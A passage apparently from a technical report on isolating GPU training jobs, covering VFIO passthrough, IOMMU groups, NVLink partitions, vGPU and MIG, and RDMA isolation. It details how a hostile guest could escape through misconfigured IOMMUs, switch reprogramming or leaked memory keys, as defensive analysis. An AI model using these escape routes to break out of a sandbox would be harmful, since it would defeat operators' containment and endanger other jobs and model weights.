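That probably makes a virtual machine safer for a GPU job on a company's own servers, even with QEMU. A host that has given all its GPUs to guests does not need to expose NVIDIA's driver to any job. Bhardwaj's advice is most convincing for CPU-only code on the same servers, where Firecracker avoids both the GPU driver and QEMU.

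## Passing GPUs and their NVLink connections into a virtual machine

Passthrough keeps a job away from the host's GPU driver, but it gives the virtual machine control of real hardware that can read and write memory by DMA, so the host has to limit what that hardware can reach.

### Moving a GPU from the host to a guest

A GPU connects to the rest of the server through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between processors and add-in hardware. Linux attaches each PCIe device to one driver at a time. Handing a GPU to a guest takes five steps:

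1. The host detaches the GPU from NVIDIA's driver. This works only if no process on the host has the GPU's device file open.
2. The host attaches the GPU to vfio-pci, a small driver that cannot operate a GPU. Its job is to make the device available to a user-space program through VFIO.
3. The VMM opens the device and tells VFIO where the guest's memory is. VFIO pins that memory and programs the IOMMU to translate every address the GPU uses. If the guest's driver tells the GPU to read a certain guest address, the IOMMU directs the read to the host page that holds it. An address outside the guest's memory has no translation, so the access fails.
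4. The VMM maps the GPU's registers into the guest. A PCIe device exposes its registers, and often its memory, through windows of addresses called BARs. Once KVM adds these windows to the guest's page tables, the guest can write to the GPU without an exit. The VMM still intercepts changes to the device's basic configuration, such as where the windows are.
5. The guest boots, finds the GPU on its virtual PCIe bus and loads NVIDIA's driver. KVM passes the GPU's interrupts to the guest.

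Monitoring software can delay the first step by keeping a GPU's device file open, and the new virtual machine may then wait for its GPU until the request times out. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough*, a guide for a project that runs virtual machines in Kubernetes clusters, recommends disabling such services.

In the third step, the VMM normally has to pin all of the guest's memory, because the guest's driver could give the GPU any page of it. Pinning can delay the start of a large guest. The host also cannot reclaim pinned pages while the guest runs, but this matters mainly on nodes packed with small sandboxes.

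With VFIO, the guest's driver communicates with the physical device and almost none of the traffic passes through the VMM, whereas with virtio the VMM carries out each request.

Linux has two interfaces for VFIO. A VMM opens a whole group of devices through the older one, but opens each device separately through the newer one, IOMMUFD. Cloud Hypervisor now supports both, while KubeVirt needed the older one as of July 2026. The hardware determines which devices must stay together, so IOMMUFD does not make it safe to split a group.

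### IOMMU groups

An IOMMU group is the smallest set of devices that the hardware can isolate from all others. Ideally each GPU has a group to itself. Devices can share a group if they can send data to one another without going through the IOMMU, for example because they are behind the same PCIe switch.

Suppose a GPU and a network card are in one IOMMU group, and an operator could give the GPU to a guest while the host kept the card. The guest's driver could make the GPU write to the address of one of the card's registers. The PCIe switch would use that address to forward the write directly to the card, so the IOMMU would never check it. Through those registers, the guest could make the card read or overwrite host memory. The IOMMU would allow this because the host's card has permission to use that memory.

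Linux does not let a VMM use one device in an IOMMU group while a host driver is using another. All the devices in a group have to go to the same virtual machine.

A PCIe feature called Access Control Services (ACS) can allow smaller IOMMU groups by forcing traffic between devices through the IOMMU. This routing can slow direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which matters for RDMA. NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* requires both ACS and an IOMMU on the host.

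An unofficial Linux patch makes the kernel report separate IOMMU groups even where the hardware lacks ACS. Passthrough then appears to work normally, but the devices can still reach one another, so separate groups no longer guarantee isolation.

### What a hostile guest can attack

Under gVisor, a flaw in NVIDIA's driver can strike the host's kernel. With passthrough, the same flaw strikes only the guest's.

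An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can also bypass NVIDIA's driver and write directly to the GPU's registers, with no filter like nvproxy in between. The host depends on the IOMMU to confine the GPU's DMA, and on VFIO and the VMM to handle the device's configuration safely. A GPU in a bad state might cause hardware errors that crash the node, and it may retain data or altered settings when it passes to the next job.

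Under gVisor, the host's driver also controls which memory the GPU uses. With passthrough, the guest runs the driver, so a misconfigured IOMMU could be enough to let the guest escape.

The host's IOMMU also doesn't protect the guest's kernel from the guest's own GPU, because it lets the GPU reach all of the guest's memory. A virtual IOMMU can add a boundary inside the guest, and Cloud Hypervisor's support for IOMMUFD makes a hardware-accelerated virtual IOMMU possible. This boundary helps protect the guest's kernel from an ordinary user's job, but the host doesn't rely on it.

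Passthrough also removes some of the set-up code that attackers have exploited. NVIDIA's list of components for Kata nodes does not include the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, whose hook ran with root privileges on the host in the NVIDIAScape flaw. Other privileged software replaces it, including the Kata runtime and a service that attaches GPUs to VFIO, but the toolkit's hooks no longer handle the container image on the host.

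The operator can patch the GPU driver by putting the new version in the guest's system image, without rebooting the host or waiting for a gVisor release that recognises it. Every job that starts afterwards will use the new driver. The driver's kernel modules must still match the guest's kernel. Kata Containers builds and signs them together, so an operator who wants a newer driver must wait for a new image or build one.

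### How a Kubernetes job gets a GPU through Kata

Before any job arrives, NVIDIA's GPU Operator attaches the node's GPUs to vfio-pci. A device plug-in reports them to Kubernetes as "pgpu" resources, meaning GPUs available for passthrough, and writes a CDI file that links each one to its VFIO device file. A researcher's request then goes through six steps:

1. The researcher submits a pod that names a Kata runtime for NVIDIA GPUs and says how many GPUs it needs. Kubernetes chooses a node with enough free ones.
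2. The kubelet, Kubernetes' agent on that node, asks the plug-in to allocate particular GPUs.
3. Kata prepares to create the virtual machine. It has not yet received the container's list of devices, so it asks the kubelet which GPUs the pod has. The CDI file leads it to each GPU's VFIO device and its address on the PCIe bus.
4. Kata starts QEMU with those GPUs attached. NVIDIA's design supports only this arrangement, called cold-plugging, and cannot add a GPU to a guest that is already running.
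5. The guest's kernel boots and starts a program called NVRC. It finds the GPUs, loads NVIDIA's driver, creates the usual device files and writes a second CDI file inside the guest. It then starts the Kata agent.
6. Kata sends the agent the container's settings, with labels that match each host VFIO device to a GPU in the guest. The agent adds the right device files and libraries to the container and starts the training script.

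The script finds the same device names as in an ordinary container, so it usually needs no changes.

Kata's developers keep the guest's file system small by building a complete Ubuntu system and then copying only the parts that a GPU guest needs. This leaves fewer tools for an attacker inside the guest, although the researcher's own image may add many more.

NVIDIA's setup requires the operator to reserve whole nodes for Kata, because a node labelled for passthrough cannot also run ordinary GPU containers. The operator must also remove any NVIDIA driver from the host, since it would interfere with attaching the GPUs to VFIO.

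### How many GPUs one Kata guest can have

Version 25.3 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator could not have run the example job with Kata because it could give a virtual machine only one GPU, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers*. Its Kata feature was a technology preview that NVIDIA did not support in production, and it covered new installations but not upgrades.

Version 26.3, from 2026, attaches NVSwitches as well as GPUs to VFIO. These chips connect a server's GPUs to one another, and a guest with several GPUs needs those connections to train efficiently. This version also replaces NVIDIA's separate Kata Manager with Kata's own installer.

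NVIDIA's guide to 26.3 requires all of a node's GPUs to go to one Kata virtual machine, yet its sample job requests only one GPU. NVIDIA's release notes for a related design, which uses version 26.3.1 for confidential computing, list single-GPU passthrough for the H100, H200 and B200, and multi-GPU passthrough on the condition that one virtual machine gets every GPU. The guide's rule therefore seems to apply to jobs that need more than one GPU.

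That suits the example job, which needs all eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* shows a request for such a machine, with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. Running two four-GPU guests on the same node is not supported, so a researcher who needs four GPUs would have to take the whole node and leave the other four idle.

Support also depends on the GPU model. NVIDIA added the B300 used in the example node to its GPU Operator in version 25.10, but the B200 is the newest GPU on the confidential-computing list. Anyone with B300 servers should test multi-GPU passthrough before planning a cluster around it.

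### Firecracker and Docker

Firecracker was designed to work without passthrough, and its website still lists "Only 5 emulated devices" as a security feature. Pull request 5870 (ShadowCurse, 2026) would let Firecracker pass PCIe devices to a guest through VFIO. It builds on the optional PCI support added in version 1.13.0, which gives a guest a PCI bus but no access to physical devices.

The proposal was still open in June 2026. Firecracker 1.16.0, released that month, does not list it among the new features.

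The proposed documentation mentions GPUs, network adapters and NVMe drives as possible devices, but the tests use NVMe drives. They therefore do not show that NVIDIA's driver would work in a Firecracker guest, let alone that eight GPUs would work together. The documentation also lists several limits:

- An operator cannot take a snapshot of a guest with a passed-through device, because Firecracker has no way to save the device's internal state. This rules out one of the main ways to start microVMs quickly.
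- Firecracker hides SR-IOV, a feature that lets one device present itself as several. The guest cannot use it to divide the device.
- The guest cannot resize or move the device's memory windows. It has to use the sizes the host has set and the addresses Firecracker assigned at the start.
- The device must support MSI-X, the modern form of PCIe interrupt.
- The guest has no IOMMU of its own.

Losing snapshots would matter little for a long training job, but it would remove much of the reason to use Firecracker for agent sandboxes that start and stop every few seconds.

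The change would also enlarge Firecracker's attack surface. The patches relax its seccomp filters to allow the system calls VFIO needs, and add code to handle a guest's access to the device's configuration. A Firecracker guest with a GPU would therefore be less isolated than one without, though the VMM could still be much smaller than QEMU.

Docker Sandboxes, which can run AI coding agents in virtual machines, has experimental support for GPU passthrough. According to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, the feature works only on Linux hosts with x86-64 processors and a GPU that nothing else is using. The user has to build a bundle of NVIDIA driver files for the guest and rebuild it after each Docker Sandboxes upgrade, because the guest's kernel may have changed. This could suit a researcher with a spare GPU in a workstation better than an operator with hundreds of nodes.

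### Eight GPUs in one guest, or four in each of two

NVLink connects GPUs to one another without using PCIe, which is much slower. In an eight-GPU server, each GPU's NVLink connections lead to the NVSwitches, which can route data from any GPU to any other. When the example job trains a model, the eight GPUs repeatedly combine their results, so a slow connection can leave all of them waiting.

Software called Fabric Manager has to set up the routes through the fabric, the network of links and switches, before the GPUs can use them. NVIDIA has included Fabric Manager in its GPU Operator since version 1.8, so that all the GPUs in a server can communicate at full NVLink speed.

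Passing several GPUs to a guest does not automatically give it NVLink. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, written in the early days of confidential computing, several GPUs in one guest would work independently without using NVLink. That may be fine for eight separate small models, but a multi-GPU training job would have to exchange data over PCIe and might run so slowly that the researcher would ask to work outside the sandbox.

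If one guest has all eight GPUs, the host can give it the NVSwitches too. The guest then runs Fabric Manager itself. A hostile job might take over the guest's kernel and reprogram the switches, but no other guest is using them, so the job can disrupt only its own training.

When two guests have four GPUs each, neither can safely control the NVLink switches. A guest that controlled them could change the other guest's routes and disrupt its job, or perhaps open a path to its GPUs. The host, or a separate virtual machine that the operator trusts, has to control the switches and run Fabric Manager.

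The IOMMU cannot isolate the two guests from each other on these links because NVLink traffic does not pass through it. Even if each GPU is in its own IOMMU group and its DMA to main memory is correctly confined, the switches may still connect it to a GPU in the other guest.

### Fabric Manager partitions

A partition is a set of GPUs that the switches connect to one another but not to GPUs outside the set. Fabric Manager lists the partitions that a server supports. On an eight-GPU server, two partitions of four would give each of two guests fast links among its own four GPUs, with no links shared between the guests.

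NVIDIA added partitions for virtual machines to its GPU Operator in version 26.7, for use with KubeVirt. The partitions rely on Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), a newer Kubernetes system that lets a job choose devices by their attributes. NVIDIA has donated its DRA driver for GPUs to the Kubernetes community.

For a two-GPU guest, the process is as follows:

1. The DRA driver labels each GPU with the partitions that it belongs to.
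2. The job requests two GPUs with the same label for partitions of size two, and Kubernetes selects a matching pair.
3. The DRA driver checks that the pair exactly matches a partition on Fabric Manager's list and activates it.
4. It attaches the GPUs to VFIO, and the virtual machine starts.
5. After the guest stops and the GPUs return to NVIDIA's driver, the DRA driver deactivates the partition.

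A free GPU is not always usable. Suppose an eight-GPU server offers two partitions of four, and one single-GPU guest is running in each. Six GPUs are free, but a new four-GPU guest cannot start because neither partition has four free GPUs. The operator can avoid this by filling one partition before starting guests in the other.

As of July 2026, Kubernetes classed both passthrough and partitioning in the DRA driver as alpha features and left them off by default. Partitioning is optional even when passthrough is on, so an operator can start several multi-GPU guests and forget to enable it. The guests may look separated to someone who checks only their virtual machines and IOMMU groups.

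Researchers using KubeVirt normally supply a virtual machine disk instead of the container image they would supply for Kata, which is extra work. An operator who needs two four-GPU sandboxes on one node may still have to use KubeVirt, because NVIDIA's 26.3 set-up for Kata gives a multi-GPU job the whole node.

With version 26.7, containers and virtual machines can use GPUs on the same node. The DRA driver first advertises each GPU twice, once for each use, so Kubernetes can assign it to two jobs before either is ready. The first job to prepare the GPU succeeds and the other fails. This scheduling problem does not give both jobs access to the GPU.

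Sharing a node this way also weakens the security argument for passthrough. The host has to keep NVIDIA's driver for the containers, and a container that exploits the driver could take over the host and then the virtual machines. Even without containers, the host's driver restarts each GPU after a guest has controlled it, so the driver has to handle whatever state a hostile guest left behind. Dedicating nodes to virtual machines removes the risk from containers and prevents the double assignments.

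Confidential computing aims to protect a guest's data even from the host. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, it requires one virtual machine to have exclusive use of the NVSwitches. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 encrypt the data they send over NVLink, so the guest does not have to trust the switches. NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support* nevertheless says that a confidential virtual machine must receive all of the node's GPUs and NVSwitches.

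### NVLink between machines

In most eight-GPU servers, NVLink connects only the GPUs within that server. NVIDIA's rack systems, such as the GB300, extend it across many machines. A GPU can then read and write the memory of a GPU in another machine if software on both machines has set up the connection.

In 2025, NVIDIA introduced Kubernetes support for this on the GB200 through the DRA driver. It uses IMEX, a service that coordinates access to GPU memory between machines. Kubernetes groups machines whose GPUs work together on a job into a "ComputeDomain". GPU Operator 26.7 can manage the feature.

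The KubeVirt passthrough guide turns ComputeDomains off, and Fabric Manager partitioning covers only HGX servers of the eight-GPU type and single-node NVL systems. A job that needs NVLink across a whole rack is therefore likely to run in ordinary containers on each machine's host kernel. This is awkward for AI developers because the jobs that use the most GPUs may also have the most valuable weights.

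In a rack system, a machine's GPUs may have connections to other machines that neither the IOMMU nor the network's firewall controls. A job that takes over one host might use those connections to reach the other machines, so the operator has to protect the software that manages the rack's links as carefully as it protects the virtual machines.

The CPUs in these systems differ too. NVIDIA's Grace processors share memory with their GPUs more closely than PCIe allows, and the DRA driver selects a special VFIO driver for those GPUs. A passthrough set-up tested on a DGX B300 may not work on a rack of GB300s.

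### Virtual GPUs and MIG

Many jobs, such as testing a small model, need only part of a GPU, which whole-GPU passthrough cannot provide. The two main ways to divide a GPU are virtual GPUs and hardware partitions.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several guests use one GPU, each with a fixed share of its memory. In the usual, time-sliced form, the guests take turns on the GPU's processing units. For example, an L40S with 48 GB of memory can serve two guests with 24 GB each or four with 12 GB each, according to *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, a guide from the open-source cloud platform Cozystack.

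To share the GPU, the host has to run NVIDIA's vGPU Manager, a privileged driver. A flaw in it may affect every guest on that GPU and possibly the host, so vGPU offers less protection than whole-GPU passthrough.

Older GPUs such as the A100 use mediated devices, which the host's driver creates in software. Newer ones use SR-IOV, which makes the GPU appear on the PCIe bus as several smaller devices. The IOMMU can then distinguish each device's DMA, but the guests still share the physical GPU and the host driver that manages it.

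vGPU also takes more work to operate. Cozystack calls its own vGPU support on newer GPUs experimental, because the operator has to assign the GPU's shares again after every reboot. The software requires a paid subscription, and each guest needs a licence token. In Cozystack's example, any user inside the guest can read the token file, so the operator should treat it as one more credential that a malicious package could steal.

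Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU in hardware into partitions with their own processing units and memory, so one job cannot slow another by using more than its share of either. Red Hat's *Hardware accelerators* says MIG is available from NVIDIA's Ampere generation onwards. A B300 can have up to seven partitions of 34 GB each, or a mixture such as two of 34 GB, one of 67 GB and one of 135 GB.

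MIG does not sandbox the code that uses a partition, because a container with a partition still sends its commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. A flaw in that driver can break the container's isolation, just as it can with a whole GPU. To give a MIG partition to a virtual machine, the node's administrator combines MIG with vGPU. GPU Operator 25.10 added support for this in KubeVirt, so a guest can have a vGPU backed by its own partition instead of one that takes turns with other vGPUs on the same GPU.

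NVLink is mostly limited to whole GPUs. NVIDIA has traditionally not allowed MIG partitions to use it for direct transfers, and has allowed vGPUs to use it only if they take up an entire physical GPU. Newer hardware and software may relax these rules, but a job small enough for part of a GPU rarely needs a fast link to another GPU.

| Method | What a guest gets | NVIDIA driver on the host | NVLink |
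|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-GPU passthrough | One or more physical GPUs | Not needed while guests have all the GPUs | Yes, if the switches have routes for them |
| Time-sliced vGPU | A share of memory and turns on the processing units | Needed | Traditionally only if the vGPU fills a GPU |
| MIG-backed vGPU | A partition with its own memory and processing units | Needed | Traditionally no |

Kata's support for shared GPUs is uneven. The Kata Containers *4.4.0* documentation has a separate guide to vGPU, but NVIDIA does not support vGPU with Kata in GPU Operator 26.3. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* rules out vGPU and MIG in confidential-computing mode.

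Nestri's *virtio-nvgpu*, a newer experimental virtual device, gives KVM guests access to an NVIDIA GPU without passthrough or vGPU. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) reports that several guests can share one GPU. The host has to keep control of the shared GPU, so guests' requests must eventually reach the host's driver. As with gVisor's nvproxy, a flaw in that driver could be enough for an escape, even though each job has its own kernel.

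## RDMA networking from inside a sandbox

The example fine-tuning job uses RDMA (remote direct memory access) cards to train one model across several servers. RDMA is fast because individual transfers bypass the kernel, but the kernel is also where a sandbox would normally check the traffic.

### How RDMA moves data

When a program sends data over an ordinary connection, it makes a system call. The kernel copies the data into memory that the network card can read, splits it into packets and tells the card to send them. *CoRD*, a 2025 paper by Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues on putting RDMA back under the operating system's control, explains how RDMA shortens this process. In a technique called kernel bypass, the program gives its request directly to the card. The card reads the data straight from the program's memory, splits it into packets and resends any that get lost. The delay can be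 as short as one microsecond.

A program has to set up a connection before it can use it:

1. The program creates a queue pair, which is one end of an RDMA connection. It has one queue for sending and one for receiving.
2. It registers a memory region, a block of memory that the card may use. The kernel pins the block in physical memory, and the card records where its pages are.
3. It creates a completion queue, where the card will report finished transfers.
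4. It exchanges details with the program on the other machine, usually over an ordinary TCP connection, and the two sides connect their queue pairs.
5. To transfer data, it puts a request in its send queue and writes to a doorbell, a register on the card that tells it to look in the queue.

Only the last step repeats for each transfer.

In a "one-sided" read or write, the remote machine's network card carries out the request without involving the CPU, so neither the kernel nor any sandbox software on that machine can observe the access.

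GPUDirect RDMA lets the network card read and write GPU memory in the same way. Without it, data leaving a GPU has to pass through main memory. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* says the GPU and the card must share the same PCIe root complex, the part of the processor that PCIe devices connect to. Researchers rarely program this themselves, because PyTorch calls NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, and NCCL uses RDMA if it finds a suitable card.

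RDMA runs mainly over InfiniBand, which has its own switches and central management software, or over Ethernet, using RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

### Checking set-up commands and transfers

RDMA set-up commands go through the kernel, mostly as ioctl calls on a device file. The host's kernel can refuse them for an ordinary container, and the Sentry can refuse them for a job in gVisor. But an RDMA transfer involves no system call, so a seccomp filter, an application kernel or the host's firewall cannot inspect it.

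The card still enforces the limits that the set-up commands established, for example by rejecting requests to use memory that the program never registered. A sandbox therefore has to set the limits on a job during set-up, and they apply for as long as the connection lasts.

Software could check every transfer if the operator gave up kernel bypass. CoRD sends each request through the host's kernel but still lets the network card read the program's memory directly. On a test cluster with 100-gigabit cards, this added between 1.0 and 1.9 microseconds to each message, whatever its size. The cards needed messages of 32 KiB to reach full speed, compared with 4 KiB under ordinary RDMA. Most of the applications tested slowed by less than 10%. The largest slowdown was 31%, in a small molecular simulation that sends very many messages.

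Training jobs often exchange large blocks of data, which would suit CoRD. But Planeta and colleagues tested it on at most eight nodes and expected much worse performance on hundreds. The network cards in a DGX B300 are also eight times as fast as those in the test, so a fixed delay per message would waste more of their capacity. CoRD is a research prototype, so operators of today's clusters have to rely on set-up checks and the network card.

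### gVisor's rdmaproxy

gVisor supports RDMA through rdmaproxy, a component that forwards a job's set-up commands to the host's RDMA driver, much as nvproxy does for GPU commands. gVisor's *RDMA Support* says that programs and libraries such as NCCL can run unmodified. GPUDirect RDMA works too if the sandbox also has GPU support. rdmaproxy reproduces the host's arrangement of RDMA devices inside the sandbox, because NCCL uses it to match each GPU with a nearby card.

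The security argument is the same as for nvproxy, and it is just as weak against flaws in the forwarded commands. Adding RDMA therefore exposes a second large driver to a job that can already reach NVIDIA's.

The operator has to turn rdmaproxy on. It supports only Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) and NVIDIA (formerly Mellanox) ConnectX cards that use Linux's mlx5 driver, including those in NVIDIA's DGX servers. The host needs Linux 5.12 or newer, the first version in which rdmaproxy can register GPU memory through dma-buf, a standard way for Linux drivers to share memory. rdmaproxy does not support NVIDIA's older nvidia-peermem module. On EFA, it also needs version 1.19.2 or newer of Amazon's NCCL plug-in.

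gVisor cannot checkpoint a sandbox that uses RDMA, meaning save its whole state and restore it later. This is different from a training checkpoint, in which the script writes the model's weights to a file. The example job can still save its progress in that way.

The job also cannot send ordinary internet traffic over its RDMA interfaces, so it needs another network connection to reach storage and exchange the details that RDMA connections require.

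**Kubernetes pods.** The most restrictive rule is that a sandbox's RDMA devices must appear in the settings of its root container, the first one that gVisor starts. In a Kubernetes pod, the root container is a small placeholder that holds the pod's namespaces open, and the researcher's script runs in a second container. Researchers normally request RDMA for the second container, as CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, tells its customers to do. gVisor does not yet support pods in which only the second container has the devices.

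The example job could therefore use rdmaproxy when a tool such as Docker starts a single container in each sandbox, but not when it runs in an ordinary Kubernetes pod. The researcher cannot fix this by editing the pod's description, which has no field for adding devices to the placeholder.

CoreWeave warns that a job without RDMA can silently fall back to TCP and may then run far more slowly than expected or hang at the start. NCCL's logs show which kind of connection it chose.

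The card's network interface must still be in the host's network namespace when gVisor creates the sandbox, and must move into the sandbox's namespace before the job connects its queue pairs. A Kubernetes network plug-in that moves the interface before gVisor creates the sandbox would break RDMA.

With RoCE, the host must also use Linux's "shared" mode for RDMA, which is the default on most systems. In this mode, RDMA devices are visible in every network namespace, so the operator has to control access through the device files.

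### Virtual network cards for microVMs

An operator can give a microVM a network card through VFIO, as with a GPU. If several guests need RDMA, SR-IOV can give each one its own virtual card, called a virtual function. Ordinary containers can use virtual functions too.

Alibaba used this design to provide RDMA to customers' jobs in RunD microVMs. *Alibaba Stellar* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, SIGCOMM 2025) describes the design's problems and the system that replaced it.

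As with a passed-through GPU, the host had to pin all of a guest's memory before the job started. This caused long delays, typically 390 seconds for a guest with 1.6 TB.

At the same rate, a guest with all 2 TB of the example node's memory would need about eight minutes. That delay hardly matters before a three-day training run, but it would annoy a researcher who keeps restarting a script to debug it. Ordinary containers avoid it because the kernel pins only the memory that a job registers.

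The PCIe switches that connect GPUs and network cards imposed another limit. To allow GPUDirect RDMA, a switch needs an entry in a lookup table for each virtual card. On one of Alibaba's server models, the table had room for 32 devices, which limited the whole server to 32 virtual cards. Some of Alibaba's inference servers held more than 100 containers, so many containers had to do without GPUDirect RDMA.

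Operators also had to choose the number of virtual cards when a server started. To change it later, they had to remove all the cards first, and creating spares took a lot of memory, at 2.4 GB each.

Some problems affected speed. On one server model, GPUDirect RDMA required settings that slowed the host's ordinary network traffic. RDMA and ordinary traffic also shared one table of forwarding rules in the network card, so one container's ordinary connections could delay another container's RDMA. Each RDMA connection followed a single path through the network, even when that path was congested and others were free.

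The example job would avoid most of these problems because it needs only its node's cards and doesn't share them. It would still have to wait for the host to pin its memory.

### How Stellar changed the design

In Stellar, Alibaba's replacement, the guest sends set-up commands to a virtio device, and the host's driver for that device can check them before acting. For transfers, the guest writes directly to its own doorbell on the physical card, and the card reads and writes the guest's memory. Two earlier research systems, HyV and MasQ, had the same basic design.

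Stellar creates a virtual card in about 1.5 seconds. The card does not need its own PCIe address, so the switch's table no longer limits how many guests can use GPUDirect RDMA. Ordinary traffic uses a separate virtual card, which is about 5% slower than before.

**Pinning on demand.** Stellar does not pin a guest's memory at the start. It does so when the guest first uses a block of memory for DMA:

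1. The driver in the guest starts a DMA operation, and Stellar looks up the memory in a list of blocks it has already pinned.
2. If the block is not on the list, the hypervisor pins it and adds its address to the IOMMU's tables.
3. The operation goes ahead. Later operations on the same block find it on the list and need no further pinning.

AI jobs tend to reuse the same buffers, so most of the delay occurs the first time a job uses each one. Lu and colleagues compared start-up times with those of HyV and MasQ, which pin everything in advance:

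| Guest memory | HyV and MasQ | Stellar |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GB | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 160 GB | 37 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1.6 TB | 305 seconds | 20 seconds |

The 305-second start-up time and the 390 seconds for pinning alone come from different designs, so they are not directly comparable.

Pinning on demand also introduced a bug. Stellar pinned memory in 2 MiB blocks, but a doorbell occupied only 4 KiB and could fall inside one. The IOMMU's table could then keep an entry for the doorbell after the guest had stopped using it. If the guest reused that address for a GPU command queue, the GPU's DMA went to the network card's doorbell instead and caused unrecoverable errors. Alibaba fixed this by moving the doorbells to a separate address range.

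Lu and colleagues describe this as a reliability problem, but the same kind of mistake could threaten a sandbox, because an outdated entry lets a device reach something the guest no longer owns.

A network card has to convert the addresses a program uses into physical ones. When the program runs in a virtual machine, a standard card does this in two stages. It first uses its memory translation table to find the address that the guest treats as physical. It then gets the real physical address from the IOMMU and stores it in a small cache.

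This cache holds tens of thousands of entries. If each entry covers a 4 KB page, the cache covers a few hundred megabytes at most, and a job that uses more GPU memory than that forces the card to repeatedly request address translations from the IOMMU. In a test with a 200-gigabit ConnectX-6 card, bandwidth fell from 190 to 170 gigabits per second once messages exceeded 2 MB, and to about 150 above 32 MB.

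Stellar's extended table stores the final address and records whether it belongs to GPU memory or main memory. The card marks requests for GPU memory as already translated, and the PCIe switch sends them straight to the GPU. Stellar's bandwidth stayed level in the same test. The researchers chose small pages to create the worst case, so the drop on a standard card would be smaller for many real jobs.

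The IOMMU does not check requests that the card has marked as translated, so the host must trust the card and the driver that fills its table. Standard cards that cache the IOMMU's translations require similar trust. Stellar's requests for main memory still go through the IOMMU.

Alibaba also reports that Stellar made training up to 14% faster. The test compared Stellar's network card with NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 on 1,024 GPUs in ordinary containers, so it does not measure Stellar's virtualization. Stellar spreads the packets of each connection over 128 paths, which helps when the network is busy. The average gain was 6% when the scheduler placed the job's parts at random and 0.72% when it placed them close together.

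A separate test on 256 GPUs compared RunD microVMs with ordinary containers, both using Stellar's network. Training speeds were almost identical, so a microVM does not have to slow down a training job's network. However, an operator with ConnectX cards cannot simply install Stellar, because it runs on a 400-gigabit card that Alibaba designed.

**Isolation between guests.** All of Stellar's virtual cards share one PCIe address. The IOMMU identifies devices by this address, so it cannot distinguish one guest's transfers from another's. The card has to separate them instead, by giving each guest its own registers and protection domain, a set of queue pairs and memory regions that work only with one another. If the card applied these domains incorrectly, one guest might reach another's memory. With SR-IOV, the IOMMU would provide a second check.

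However, Stellar gives the host some control over set-up commands, which passthrough does not. A guest with a passed-through card sends these commands without involving any host software (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *MTRDMA*, 2026).

| Arrangement | Software outside the job's control that handles set-up commands | Software outside the job's control that handles each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host's kernel | None |
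| gVisor with rdmaproxy | Sentry and host's kernel | None |
| MicroVM with a passed-through card | None, if the job controls its guest's kernel | None |
| MicroVM with Stellar | Host's virtio driver | None |
| Container with CoRD | Host's kernel | Host's kernel |

### What keeps jobs apart on the network

A firewall on the node's ordinary network does not affect RDMA traffic. A job with an RDMA card may be able to contact any other card on the same fabric unless the fabric itself prevents this.

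**Partition keys.** InfiniBand divides a fabric into partitions, and cards in different partitions cannot communicate. A central program called the subnet manager assigns each partition's key to the cards in that partition. According to NVIDIA, InfiniBand's keys are access tokens and play no part in cryptography, so a partition does not hide traffic from someone who can tap the network.

Partitions do not help if an operator leaves every machine in the default one. Oracle says virtual machines on its Exadata systems all use the same partition key unless the operator sets up custom partitions. NVIDIA recommends giving each tenant a separate partition and making ordinary nodes "limited" members of the default partition, which lets them communicate with full members, such as management servers, but not with one another.

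"Tenant" usually means a customer of a cloud company, so an AI developer may have only one partition for all its researchers. This keeps other customers out, but a malicious package in one researcher's job could still contact the cards that every colleague's job is using. To prevent that, the operator needs smaller partitions, ideally one per job.

Anyone who controls the subnet manager can change the partitions. NVIDIA therefore warns that partitions offer reliable protection only if the operator has secured both the subnet manager and Unified Fabric Manager, its InfiniBand management software. (The similarly named Fabric Manager sets up NVLink.) InfiniBand has separate management keys to stop ordinary nodes from issuing management commands. In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced security profiles that configure partitions and management keys automatically and keep checking the settings, so operators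 are less likely to forget one.

On Ethernet, operators can separate tenants with VLANs, VXLANs and virtual network identifiers, as Penguin Solutions' *Tenancy Network Isolation* explains. They label traffic so that switches keep it within one virtual network.

Even when the switches separate machines correctly, the software on a machine can let the wrong job join a network. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in Slingshot, HPE's RDMA network for supercomputers. Slingshot's switches can restrict each virtual network to authorised network cards. On each node, a driver decides which users may join which network by checking the user ID of the program requesting access.

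Containers defeat this check. A job that is root inside a user namespace can switch to any user ID there, and the driver would accept it as that user. Having the driver look up the real host ID would not be enough under Kubernetes, which ran all the containers as the same host user. A user namespace can protect the host from some escapes, but here it weakened network protection.

The researchers changed the driver to check the job's network namespace, which the job cannot alter, and gave each Kubernetes job its own virtual network. The driver checks only when a program creates its end of a connection, so a program that is slow to exit could keep using a network after its job has ended. Their system therefore waits 30 seconds before reassigning a network's number to another job and requires the old job's pods to stop within that time.

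**Memory keys.** Partitions and virtual networks determine which machines a job can contact, while memory keys determine which memory it can use on those machines. When a program registers a memory region, it receives a key that a remote machine must present to read or write the region. The card checks the key and the protection domain in hardware.

A memory key is also just a token, so the card will accept it from any attacker who learns it and has a connection in the same protection domain. The keys therefore protect a program from unconnected machines on the fabric, but not from the peers it connects to.

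Suppose the example job runs on four nodes, each with its own sandbox. The four copies of the script exchange memory keys so they can combine their results. An attacker who takes over one copy can read or change whatever the other three have made available to it, which may include parts of the model. Software on the other nodes will not detect the access, because their CPUs take no part in it. The attacker cannot reach the rest of those nodes' memory, because the script never registered it.

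### Jobs that share a network card

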